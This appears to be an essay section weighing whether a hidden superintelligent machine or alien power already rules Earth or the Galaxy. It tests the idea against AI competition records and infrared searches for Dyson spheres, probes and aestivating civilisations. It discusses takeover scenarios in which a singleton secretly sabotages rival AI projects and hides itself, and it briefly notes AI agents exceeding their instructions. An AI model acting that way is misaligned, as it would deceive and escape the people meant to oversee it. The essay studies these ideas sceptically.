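### Whether a machine already rules the Earth

A machine singleton might already exist here. Humans might have built it in secret, it might have come from another star, or an earlier technological species on Earth might have left it behind.

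The Great Silence is not evidence that humans have built a superintelligent machine in recent decades, because the light we receive from nearly all the stars in the Galaxy left them long before computers existed. Such a machine could explain the silence only by falsifying what our telescopes record. A machine from another star could be part of a dominant power, but we would need reason to believe that power exists before expecting one of its outposts on Earth.

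Bostrom writes that a machine singleton could be "virtually undetectable" to the people living under it. It might only enforce a few background conditions, such as a ban on building certain weapons. It would not have to be rigid or interfere in details, as large human bureaucracies tend to do, and it might even encourage diversity if that served its goals. Bostrom does not suggest that such a singleton already exists.

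Few people have argued seriously for or against the existence of a superintelligent machine on Earth. One reader of "The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard" suggested that a self-improving intelligence may have reached us from elsewhere long ago and could easily hide anything it wanted from us. The reader thought the probability was not negligible but gave no evidence. A forum post, *Risk spectrum for undisclosed AGI development and deployment*, lists hypothetical scenarios in which someone might secretly develop general AI, from a benevolent system that quietly reduces risks to one that pursues goals nobody else can check. Most writing on superintelligence assumes that it lies in the future. Any case for or against a hidden machine therefore has to start from what such a machine would do.

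### What suppression would do to rival projects

Bostrom thinks a singleton could form when one agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or another technology. Writers on AI usually call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. The agency could then use its lead to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to its security. For a machine singleton, the most important of these would probably be AI, since another superintelligence is the rival most likely to defeat it.

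If such a machine existed and acted this way, rival AI projects should stall, fail or converge. They might stop progressing while still too weak to threaten it. Those that came too close might collapse through sabotage or apparent accidents. Or the systems they produced might all serve the machine's goals.

The public record instead shows AI developers repeatedly overtaking one another. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that measures AI progress, counts 17 changes of lead on its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Each change required a developer to beat the best score so far, so the best systems improved as the lead changed hands. Edwards and Emberson (May 2026) found that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading ones by about four months. A ruler trying to keep powerful AI out of other hands would presumably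 want to prevent the release of such models, because thousands of private copies would be much harder to watch than a few companies.

The leading AI systems would have similar abilities even if no dominant intelligence existed, because the companies that build them hire from the same pool of researchers, use similar hardware and read one another's papers. To support the hypothesis, the systems would have to share some unexpected goal that benefited a hidden party.

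AI agents also took unauthorised actions in 2026, and people discovered and investigated these incidents. They show that some present systems will exceed their instructions, but they are weak evidence about a hidden superintelligence, because one that was good at hiding would not be among them. The index has a similar limit, since it cannot include a system known only within a secret project. The open competition is evidence against a ruler that suppresses its rivals, but not against a secret system that does not interfere with them.

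### A ruler that tolerates weak rivals

A defender can say that the ruler intervenes only when a rival crosses some threshold. It might ignore today's AI because no existing system could threaten it, just as a government might ignore a small club that passes resolutions against it. Such restraint would be reasonable for a powerful machine, and it would fit Bostrom's picture of a ruler that enforces only a few conditions.

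But below the threshold, a world with such a ruler would look exactly like a world without one. Suppose we initially give a strict ruler and a tolerant one a probability of 0.5 per cent each, and no ruler 99 per cent. Suppose also that a record of open competition like the present one has a 5 per cent chance under a strict ruler and an 80 per cent chance under either of the other hypotheses. Given that record, the probability of a strict ruler falls to about 0.03 per cent, while that of a tolerant ruler stays at about 0.5 per cent. The record is not evidence for or against the tolerant ruler, so any reason to believe in one must come from elsewhere.

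The threshold also has to lie above everything that rivals have achieved so far. If defenders of the hypothesis raise it whenever a new system appears, no amount of progress can count against the hypothesis. To make it testable, they have to set a level in advance, such as an AI that can improve itself without human help or a probe that can copy itself. If several independent projects then failed just short of that level, and shortages, technical problems and decisions to stop for safety could not explain the failures, that would be evidence for a ruler. If a project passed the level and nobody intervened, that version of the hypothesis would be false.

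Tolerating rivals would also be risky for a ruler, because the closer they came to its own abilities, the less time it would have to stop one that improved suddenly. A ruler that cared greatly about its security would therefore set a low threshold for intervening, and each advance in AI makes a low threshold less plausible. A ruler far beyond anything humans can build could safely set a much higher threshold, and AI research may never come close enough to test it.

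## What traces a takeover would leave and what searches have found

A dominant power might have left traces in space even if it never reacts to anything people build. The fifth premise of the argument for such a power is that neither its expansion nor its enforcement has left a trace we would have noticed. How plausible this is depends on what the power has been doing. If it uses the energy and material of many stars, those stars should look different. If it only polices newcomers, it might need only small, scattered machines. If it had to defeat rivals, there might be ruins.

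Astronomers have searched mainly for the use of energy, because its effects could be visible from other galaxies.

### Why colonists should be visible

Hanson expects colonists to change what they occupy in ways we could see, because natural systems are unlikely to suit them perfectly. Some visible changes would take little effort, such as altering a star's spectrum by dropping a small amount of nuclear waste into it. He thinks colonists might even dismantle stars well within a million years of arriving.

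None of this seems to have happened nearby. Jupiter and the Sun are intact, and nobody has rebuilt most of the asteroid belt. Hanson thinks we would also know if colonists had heavily used most nearby stars and left only ours alone.

The novelist Stanisław Lem, whom Crawford quotes, suggested that astronomers might miss artificial objects because they treat anything not clearly artificial as natural, and that the more theories they have, the harder it therefore becomes to prove that a signal was intended. Crawford thinks we should keep this in mind, but he doubts that it explains the silence, because he expects we would recognise many alien activities immediately. Lem's point is strongest for structures whose purpose we can't guess. Heat is a better sign to look for, because any large user of energy should produce it, whatever the energy is for.

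### Waste heat

A computer turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and a motor's work ends up as heat through friction. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy (roughly, disorder) of an isolated system never decreases, so a machine that runs continuously must pass entropy to its surroundings. In space it normally does this by radiating heat. A machine that absorbed starlight and radiated nothing would grow hotter until it failed.

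In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for this radiation around stars that a civilization had surrounded with solar collectors. Such a structure, now called a Dyson sphere, could be a swarm of separate collectors and would not have to cover the whole star.

Suppose a complete shell surrounds the Sun at the Earth's distance, absorbs all the sunlight and radiates it from its outer surface as efficiently as possible. Each square metre receives 1,361 watts and must give off the same amount. A perfect radiator at temperature T gives off σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, so

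T = (1,361 / σ)^(1/4) ≈ 394 kelvin

or about 121 °C. To find the wavelength at which such an object radiates most strongly, in micrometres, we divide 2,898 by its temperature, which gives about 7.4. Sunlight peaks near 0.5 micrometres. From outside, the Sun would vanish from visible light, but the shell would give off just as much power in the infrared.

The same calculation gives the figures for shells of other sizes.

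| Distance from the Sun (Earth's = 1) | Temperature | Strongest wavelength | Area (Earth's distance = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 700 K | 4.1 micrometres | 0.1 |
| 1 | 394 K | 7.4 micrometres | 1 |
| 15.5 | 100 K | 29 micrometres | 240 |
| 172 | 30 K | 97 micrometres | 30,000 |

Dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, so an infrared glow doesn't prove the presence of technology. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) suggests using spectra to distinguish dust from Dyson spheres, which should have smooth spectra without the features that silicate dust produces.

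A power could avoid this test without breaking the second law. It could store the energy it collected, send its waste heat where nobody was looking, or build a shell so large and cold that present surveys would miss it. Each method would make its task harder. A 30-kelvin shell, for example, would need about 30,000 times the surface area of one at the Earth's distance from the Sun. The easiest way to avoid detection would be to use very little energy.

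### A hundred thousand galaxies

The largest published search for civilisations that use whole galaxies relied on WISE, a space telescope that mapped the sky in the infrared. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) examined about 100,000 galaxies that appeared as more than points in WISE's images. The only earlier search of this kind in a refereed journal covered 163 galaxies.

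Griffith and colleagues modelled each galaxy as a population of old stars, with part of the starlight turned into waste heat at 100 to 600 kelvin. Real galaxies contain warm dust, which the model counts as waste heat, so its results are upper limits on how much starlight any civilisation there could be using. After removing flaws in the data and checking images by eye, they catalogued 563 very red objects.

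No galaxy in the sample turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into heat of this kind. Fifty gave off enough infrared light that they could be converting more than 50 per cent. Griffith and colleagues presume that these are natural galaxies forming stars in thick dust, but had not rigorously verified this. For a civilisation that made its energy by means other than collecting starlight, the limit is much looser, at 5.7 times the output of the galaxy's stars.

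If the 100,000 galaxies are a fair sample, finding none with more than 85 per cent of its starlight in use implies with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 33,000 galaxies exceed that level. This is strong evidence against powers that spread through galaxies and use nearly everything they find, but no evidence against more modest ones. A tenth of a large galaxy's starlight is the output of billions of stars, yet in most galaxies this search would not have distinguished a civilisation using that much from dust.

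To justify the search, Griffith and colleagues compare two kinds of progress. Covering the Sun would take about 10¹⁷ times as many solar panels as humanity has, but the nearest star is only a few thousand times farther away than our most distant probes. A civilisation able to enclose a star should therefore have mastered interstellar travel already, and could spread through a galaxy. The comparison also implies that a civilisation might spread through a galaxy long before it could enclose a star. If it then chose to stop growing, surveys of waste heat would miss it even though it controlled the galaxy.

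### Seven stars that looked like Dyson spheres

Within our Galaxy, astronomers can search star by star. Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, began by looking for unexplained infrared light from more than 100 million stars. Its strictest limit, set in 2022, was that no more than about 1 star in 100,000 could have a partial Dyson sphere. Across the whole Galaxy, that would still allow about a million of them.

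The next search tried to identify individual candidates. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, started with about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light years. They combined visible, near-infrared and WISE measurements and narrowed the list in stages:

- About 320,000 stars had detections at both 12 and 22 micrometres, where the heat of a Dyson sphere should stand out.
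- Of these, 11,243 resembled at least one of 220,745 models of a star with a partial sphere, at 100 to 700 kelvin and covering at least a tenth of the star.
- A neural network removed stars that seemed to lie in dusty nebulae, which left 5,732.
- Tests for youth, variability and other problems, followed by a minimum signal strength, left 368.
- Inspection by eye removed all but seven. Most of the rejected stars, 328 of them, had light from another object mixed in.

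All seven survivors were M dwarfs, small red stars. Their extra infrared light matched what would be expected from spheres at roughly 100 to 275 kelvin absorbing up to about 16 per cent of the starlight. Discs of dust can produce a similar excess, but astronomers had not seen discs this bright around ordinary M dwarfs. In a further *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found nothing unusual about the stars themselves. Stars with so much dust are usually young, but those with spectra showed no sign of youth.

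The WISE images were not sharp enough to rule out contamination from other objects. They blur together objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart at 12 micrometres, and less than about 12 arcseconds apart at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A distant galaxy almost directly behind a star can therefore add its infrared light to the star's. The most likely contaminants were hot, dust-obscured galaxies, in which gas falling towards a giant black hole heats the surrounding dust. These galaxies are bright at both wavelengths but may be too faint in visible light to appear in ordinary images.

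Radio observations provided the first good evidence that background galaxies could explain some of the Dyson sphere candidates. Archival surveys contained radio sources close to candidates A, B and G, which are M dwarfs, a type of star that seldom emits detectable radio waves. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) reports that the source near G is the active centre of a galaxy about 5 arcseconds from the star. The longer-wavelength infrared light also came from that galaxy, which could make G look like an excellent candidate even though it is otherwise a normal star.

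*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) then compared the positions of the other stars with the exact positions of their infrared light, allowing for the stars' movement between observations. It found clear signs of background objects for candidates B and C, suggestive signs for A, marginal signs for E and F, and no obvious sign for D.

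But D had a galaxy behind it as well. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope, which can separate objects that WISE blurs together. In each case, a galaxy billions of light years away appeared about 1 arcsecond from the star and produced the excess infrared light. A Dyson sphere would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, so it would have looked like part of the star. Wherever they could measure a star separately from the background galaxy, the star's infrared light was normal.

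Suazo and colleagues expected background galaxies to affect only about two of their stars. They got this estimate by multiplying the chance of an alignment, about 1 in 90,000, by the roughly 200,000 stars with good detections at the longer wavelengths. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some stars may have been in that group only because a galaxy made them bright enough. Applying the same chance to all 5 million stars gives about 60 alignments, but this is too many because later checks would have removed a lot of them. Zackrisson and colleagues consider it entirely possible that background galaxies explain all seven candidates.

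The episode favours Hanson's view that the sky looks natural. The stars were chosen because they resembled Dyson spheres, and better observations have so far made a Dyson sphere a less likely explanation every time. The episode also shows how hard the search is. Only about 1 in 20,000 of the Galaxy's stars are within 1,000 light years, and the filters that remove galaxies, dust and young stars could also remove a real sphere.

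### Ruins

A power that fought for its position might have left shattered planets, abandoned machines or the remains of its enemies' Dyson spheres. Barlow's argument that an all-out war would have used up planets and gas clouds applies only to the largest conflicts. A war over a few hundred systems would have left nearly all of the Galaxy unchanged.

Large structures may also not last long enough to be found. Crawford cites work by Brian Lacki suggesting that Dyson spheres could be short-lived without maintenance, because abandoned parts collide and grind one another into debris. It is uncertain how long the wreckage would stay recognisable. If each ruin stayed visible for a million years, which is a generous guess, and 1,000 civilisations had lost such structures at random times over 10 billion years, the expected number visible in the Galaxy today would be 0.1. The absence of obvious battlefields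 is therefore weak evidence that no battles took place.

A power that arose long before anyone else may have had no one to fight. It would have stopped each newcomer separately, perhaps while the newcomer still occupied one planet.

### How little enforcement might need

A network that only watches for newcomers could have very little mass by astronomical standards. If the power kept a one-tonne probe at each of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars, the probes would total 10¹⁴ kilograms, the mass of an asteroid about 4.6 kilometres across with twice the density of water.

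The network's energy use could be just as small. At one kilowatt per probe, it would consume 10¹⁴ watts, about five times humanity's current use and less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. That heat would be spread over the entire Galaxy, so no infrared survey could detect it.

The probes might have to do more than watch, though. A one-tonne probe hitting a planet at a tenth of the speed of light would release as much energy as about 110 million tonnes of TNT, roughly twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. That is enough to devastate a region but not to end a civilisation. To stop a civilisation, the probe would have to redirect an asteroid or build a larger force from local material. If it could double its mass every year, it would reach a billion tonnes in about 30 years.

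A small network is therefore only plausible if its probes can grow quickly or act early. Their growth might be visible, but only briefly. If a newcomer appeared somewhere in the Galaxy once every million years, and stopping it took a century of easily visible activity, an observer would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of living during that activity. The observer would also have to be looking at the right star.

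### Searches of the solar system

If there is a probe at every star, there is one in the solar system. Crawford argues that searching the solar system for artefacts has an advantage over listening for signals, because a signal has to reach us while we are listening, whereas an object could have arrived at any time in the past 4.5 billion years. But in 2026 he was still urging scientists to start such searches.

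Nobody has searched the Solar System thoroughly enough to rule out a small probe. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* concluded in 2011 that searches had been too limited for us to expect to have noticed one. The Moon is among the best-mapped places, and NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter can photograph it with pixels about half a metre wide. A one-metre probe would fill about four of the roughly 150 trillion pixels needed to cover the surface. It could also be buried or look like a boulder.

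The asteroid belt is much harder to search. A probe one metre across reflects about a millionth as much sunlight as an equally reflective asteroid one kilometre across at the same distance. Hanson allows that even small colonies there could be hard to detect.

An unsuccessful search of a small part of the solar system should change our beliefs very little. Suppose we thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a probe was here, and then searched 1 per cent of its possible hiding places without finding it. The chance would fall only to about 9.9 per cent.

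Traces of a machine left behind by an earlier technological species on Earth would be hard to find, because geological processes destroy evidence. In *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank asked whether geologists could detect an industrial civilisation from many millions of years before humans. Buildings and other direct remains would be unlikely to survive, since erosion and the movement of the crust destroy most old surfaces and very few organisms become fossils. A better clue would be a thin layer of sediment with an unusual mixture of carbon isotopes, signs of rapid warming, and perhaps synthetic chemicals or long-lived radioactive elements.

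Natural events can leave some of the same traces as an industrial civilisation. About 56 million years ago, for example, a large release of carbon warmed the planet and left a mark in sediments around the world. Schmidt and Frank wanted to work out which traces could distinguish an earlier industrial civilisation from a natural event, though they did not believe that one had existed.

Their argument explains a lack of traces better for a short-lived species than for one that founded a dominant power. A species that mined, travelled through space and built machines to last for millions of years would have had more chances to leave traces, including on the Moon, where there is almost no erosion. No one has found such a trace, but geologists and astronomers have looked in very few places.

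### Waiting for a colder universe

A small network could police the Galaxy, but this does not explain why its owner would leave nearly all the Galaxy's energy unused. One proposed reason is that the owner is waiting. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that old civilisations may be aestivating, or lying dormant as some animals do in a hot season.

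The idea depends on Landauer's limit, the least energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever receives the heat. The coldest natural receiver will eventually be the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now at about 2.7 kelvin and cools as the universe expands. In roughly 1.4 trillion years it will fall to a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, so a unit of energy saved until then would allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it would now. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would take control of its resources early, then shut almost everything down until the universe had cooled.

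An aestivating civilisation would resemble a dominant power in many ways. Sandberg and colleagues assume that it arose long before us, spread over a large volume, solved its internal coordination problems as a singleton would, and could hold its territory against others. They say it would also have to limit the technology of young civilisations inside its borders or eventually let them into its system. It would therefore have a reason both to leave resources unused and to stop others from using them.

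The hypothesis predicts that the sleepers would suppress natural processes that waste what they are saving. Stars seem to be a counterexample, since they radiate energy into space. But the loss might be tolerable, because fusing hydrogen into helium converts only about 0.7 per cent of its mass into energy. The loss would matter much less to a civilisation that could convert the remaining mass into energy than to one that depended on fusion.

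A stronger objection, from Bennett, Hanson and Riedel's *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), is that a computer need not send its entropy into the background radiation. Suppose a civilisation has a hot rock and a cold one. Heat flowing between them can drive an engine that powers the erasure of bits, with the entropy going into the colder rock, until both rocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends on how far from equilibrium the rocks were at the start, not on the temperature of the sky.

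The present universe is full of such differences, with hot stars beside cold planets and dust. A civilisation could use them now without losing any of the later benefit. Waiting would help only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every difference within it. If that matter had then settled at temperature T_R while the sky was at T, the number of bits it could erase would be

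N = C/(k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

where C is the heat capacity of the matter. Letting the sky cool from a tenth of the matter's temperature to a thousandth would increase N about 148 times. But by that stage the civilisation would have no burning stars left within reach, and we see burning stars everywhere.

Bennett and colleagues find that the cooling sky is an additional reason to expand. With a little matter, a civilisation can build an insulated container and trap some of today's radiation inside. Once the sky outside has cooled, it can use the temperature difference to do useful work, so even inert matter is worth having.

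Both papers simplify cosmology, and Bennett and colleagues concede that a more realistic treatment of the background radiation might undermine both arguments. But the case for waiting depends on the background radiation being the only thing that can absorb the entropy, which is false in our universe, so a power that wanted to compute as much as possible should already be at work on the stars.

### Other reasons for a small footprint

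Advanced machines may be so efficient that they need very little energy. A superintelligence might well run on less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and none of the surveys described here would detect a machine using even that much. A billionth of the Sun's output is about 20,000 times as much power as humanity uses.

Efficiency lowers the energy needed for each calculation, but it does not limit how many calculations anyone wants to do. An efficient machine with an open-ended goal could still achieve more with a second star. Efficiency also does not explain why the dominant power would leave that star open to rivals. It makes rivals harder to suppress, because they could become dangerous while using very little energy, and the power would have to look for small installations as well as large ones.

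Deliberate stealth explains the unused stars more directly, since using them would reveal the user. A power that feared someone beyond its borders might give up their energy to stay hidden. But less cautious rivals could then use those stars, so it would also need a way to stop them without being seen. A power hiding from a single planet could direct its waste heat elsewhere. To hide from observers in every direction, it would have to use less energy or make its radiation much colder. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* notes another weakness in hypotheses of this kind: people consider them because they might explain the silence, not because they are independently plausible.

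The remaining suggestion is that the power has no interest in growth. Hanson doubts that this would keep a society small, because even people absorbed in virtual worlds would probably want more matter and energy for better computers, and would want to spread out in case of a local disaster. He also argues that a population growing at historic rates, which he puts at more than 0.001 per cent a year, would exceed the physical limits on computation in the observable universe within a million years. Growth of 0.001 per cent a year is too slow for this, since it would multiply a population only about 22,000 times in that period. Growth of 0.1 per cent a year would multiply it about 10⁴³⁴ times, so his conclusion holds for any society that grows at even a modest rate.

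A singleton with limited goals might not grow at all, but that would not explain why nobody else had taken the stars it left unused. The singleton would also have to care about its safety and guard those stars.

Limited goals combined with a fear of rivals seems the most coherent explanation for a small footprint. The power would have no use for more stars, and a 10¹⁴-kilogram network would be far easier to maintain than an occupied Galaxy. This explanation also avoids the weakness of simple indifference, because every star would have a guard.

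Such a guard could stop a newcomer on one planet but not an invader backed by a whole galaxy. Hanson's reasoning suggests that fear of such an invader should make the power use every star it can, but it might be able to wait for a warning instead. If another civilisation set out from the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, at 99 per cent of light speed, the light from its departure would arrive about 25,000 years before the invaders. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that self-copying machines could dismantle Mercury in about 31 years, so probes already at every star would have ample time to arm themselves. The power could therefore hold its resources in reserve, provided that it noticed the departure and its machines could build that quickly.

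### Which powers the searches can reach

None of the galaxies that Griffith and colleagues examined contains a power that converts more than 85 per cent of the galaxy's starlight into heat at ordinary infrared wavelengths. Closer to home, no power has dismantled the solar system's planets or settled the Earth in an obvious way, and the nearby stars look natural. These local observations rule out a ruler of our region that uses most of what it controls.

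A power that grows without limit is unlikely to exist close enough for its effects to have had time to reach us, though the surveys are much weaker evidence against very fast expanders, which would arrive soon after their light. The rebuttal of the aestivation hypothesis also makes a nearby, idle power devoted to computation unlikely. A power is also unlikely to have built partial Dyson spheres around a substantial share of the Galaxy's stars, at least if the spheres are warm enough for WISE to detect.

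These surveys could have missed a dominant power. It could have enclosed a few thousand stars far from the Sun, or built shells too cold for the surveys to detect. It could also have a one-tonne probe at every star, including ours, and no infrared search would have detected the network. If it controlled what our instruments record, as in Baxter's planetarium, no search of the sky could test for it.

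Better telescopes will narrow only part of this range. Zackrisson and colleagues mention two proposed infrared missions for the 2030s, PRIMA and GREX-PLUS, that could map large areas more sharply than WISE and so help separate unusual stars from the galaxies behind them. This would make Dyson spheres easier to confirm or dismiss, but finding a small, cold probe would require searching the solar system in far more detail than anyone has yet attempted.
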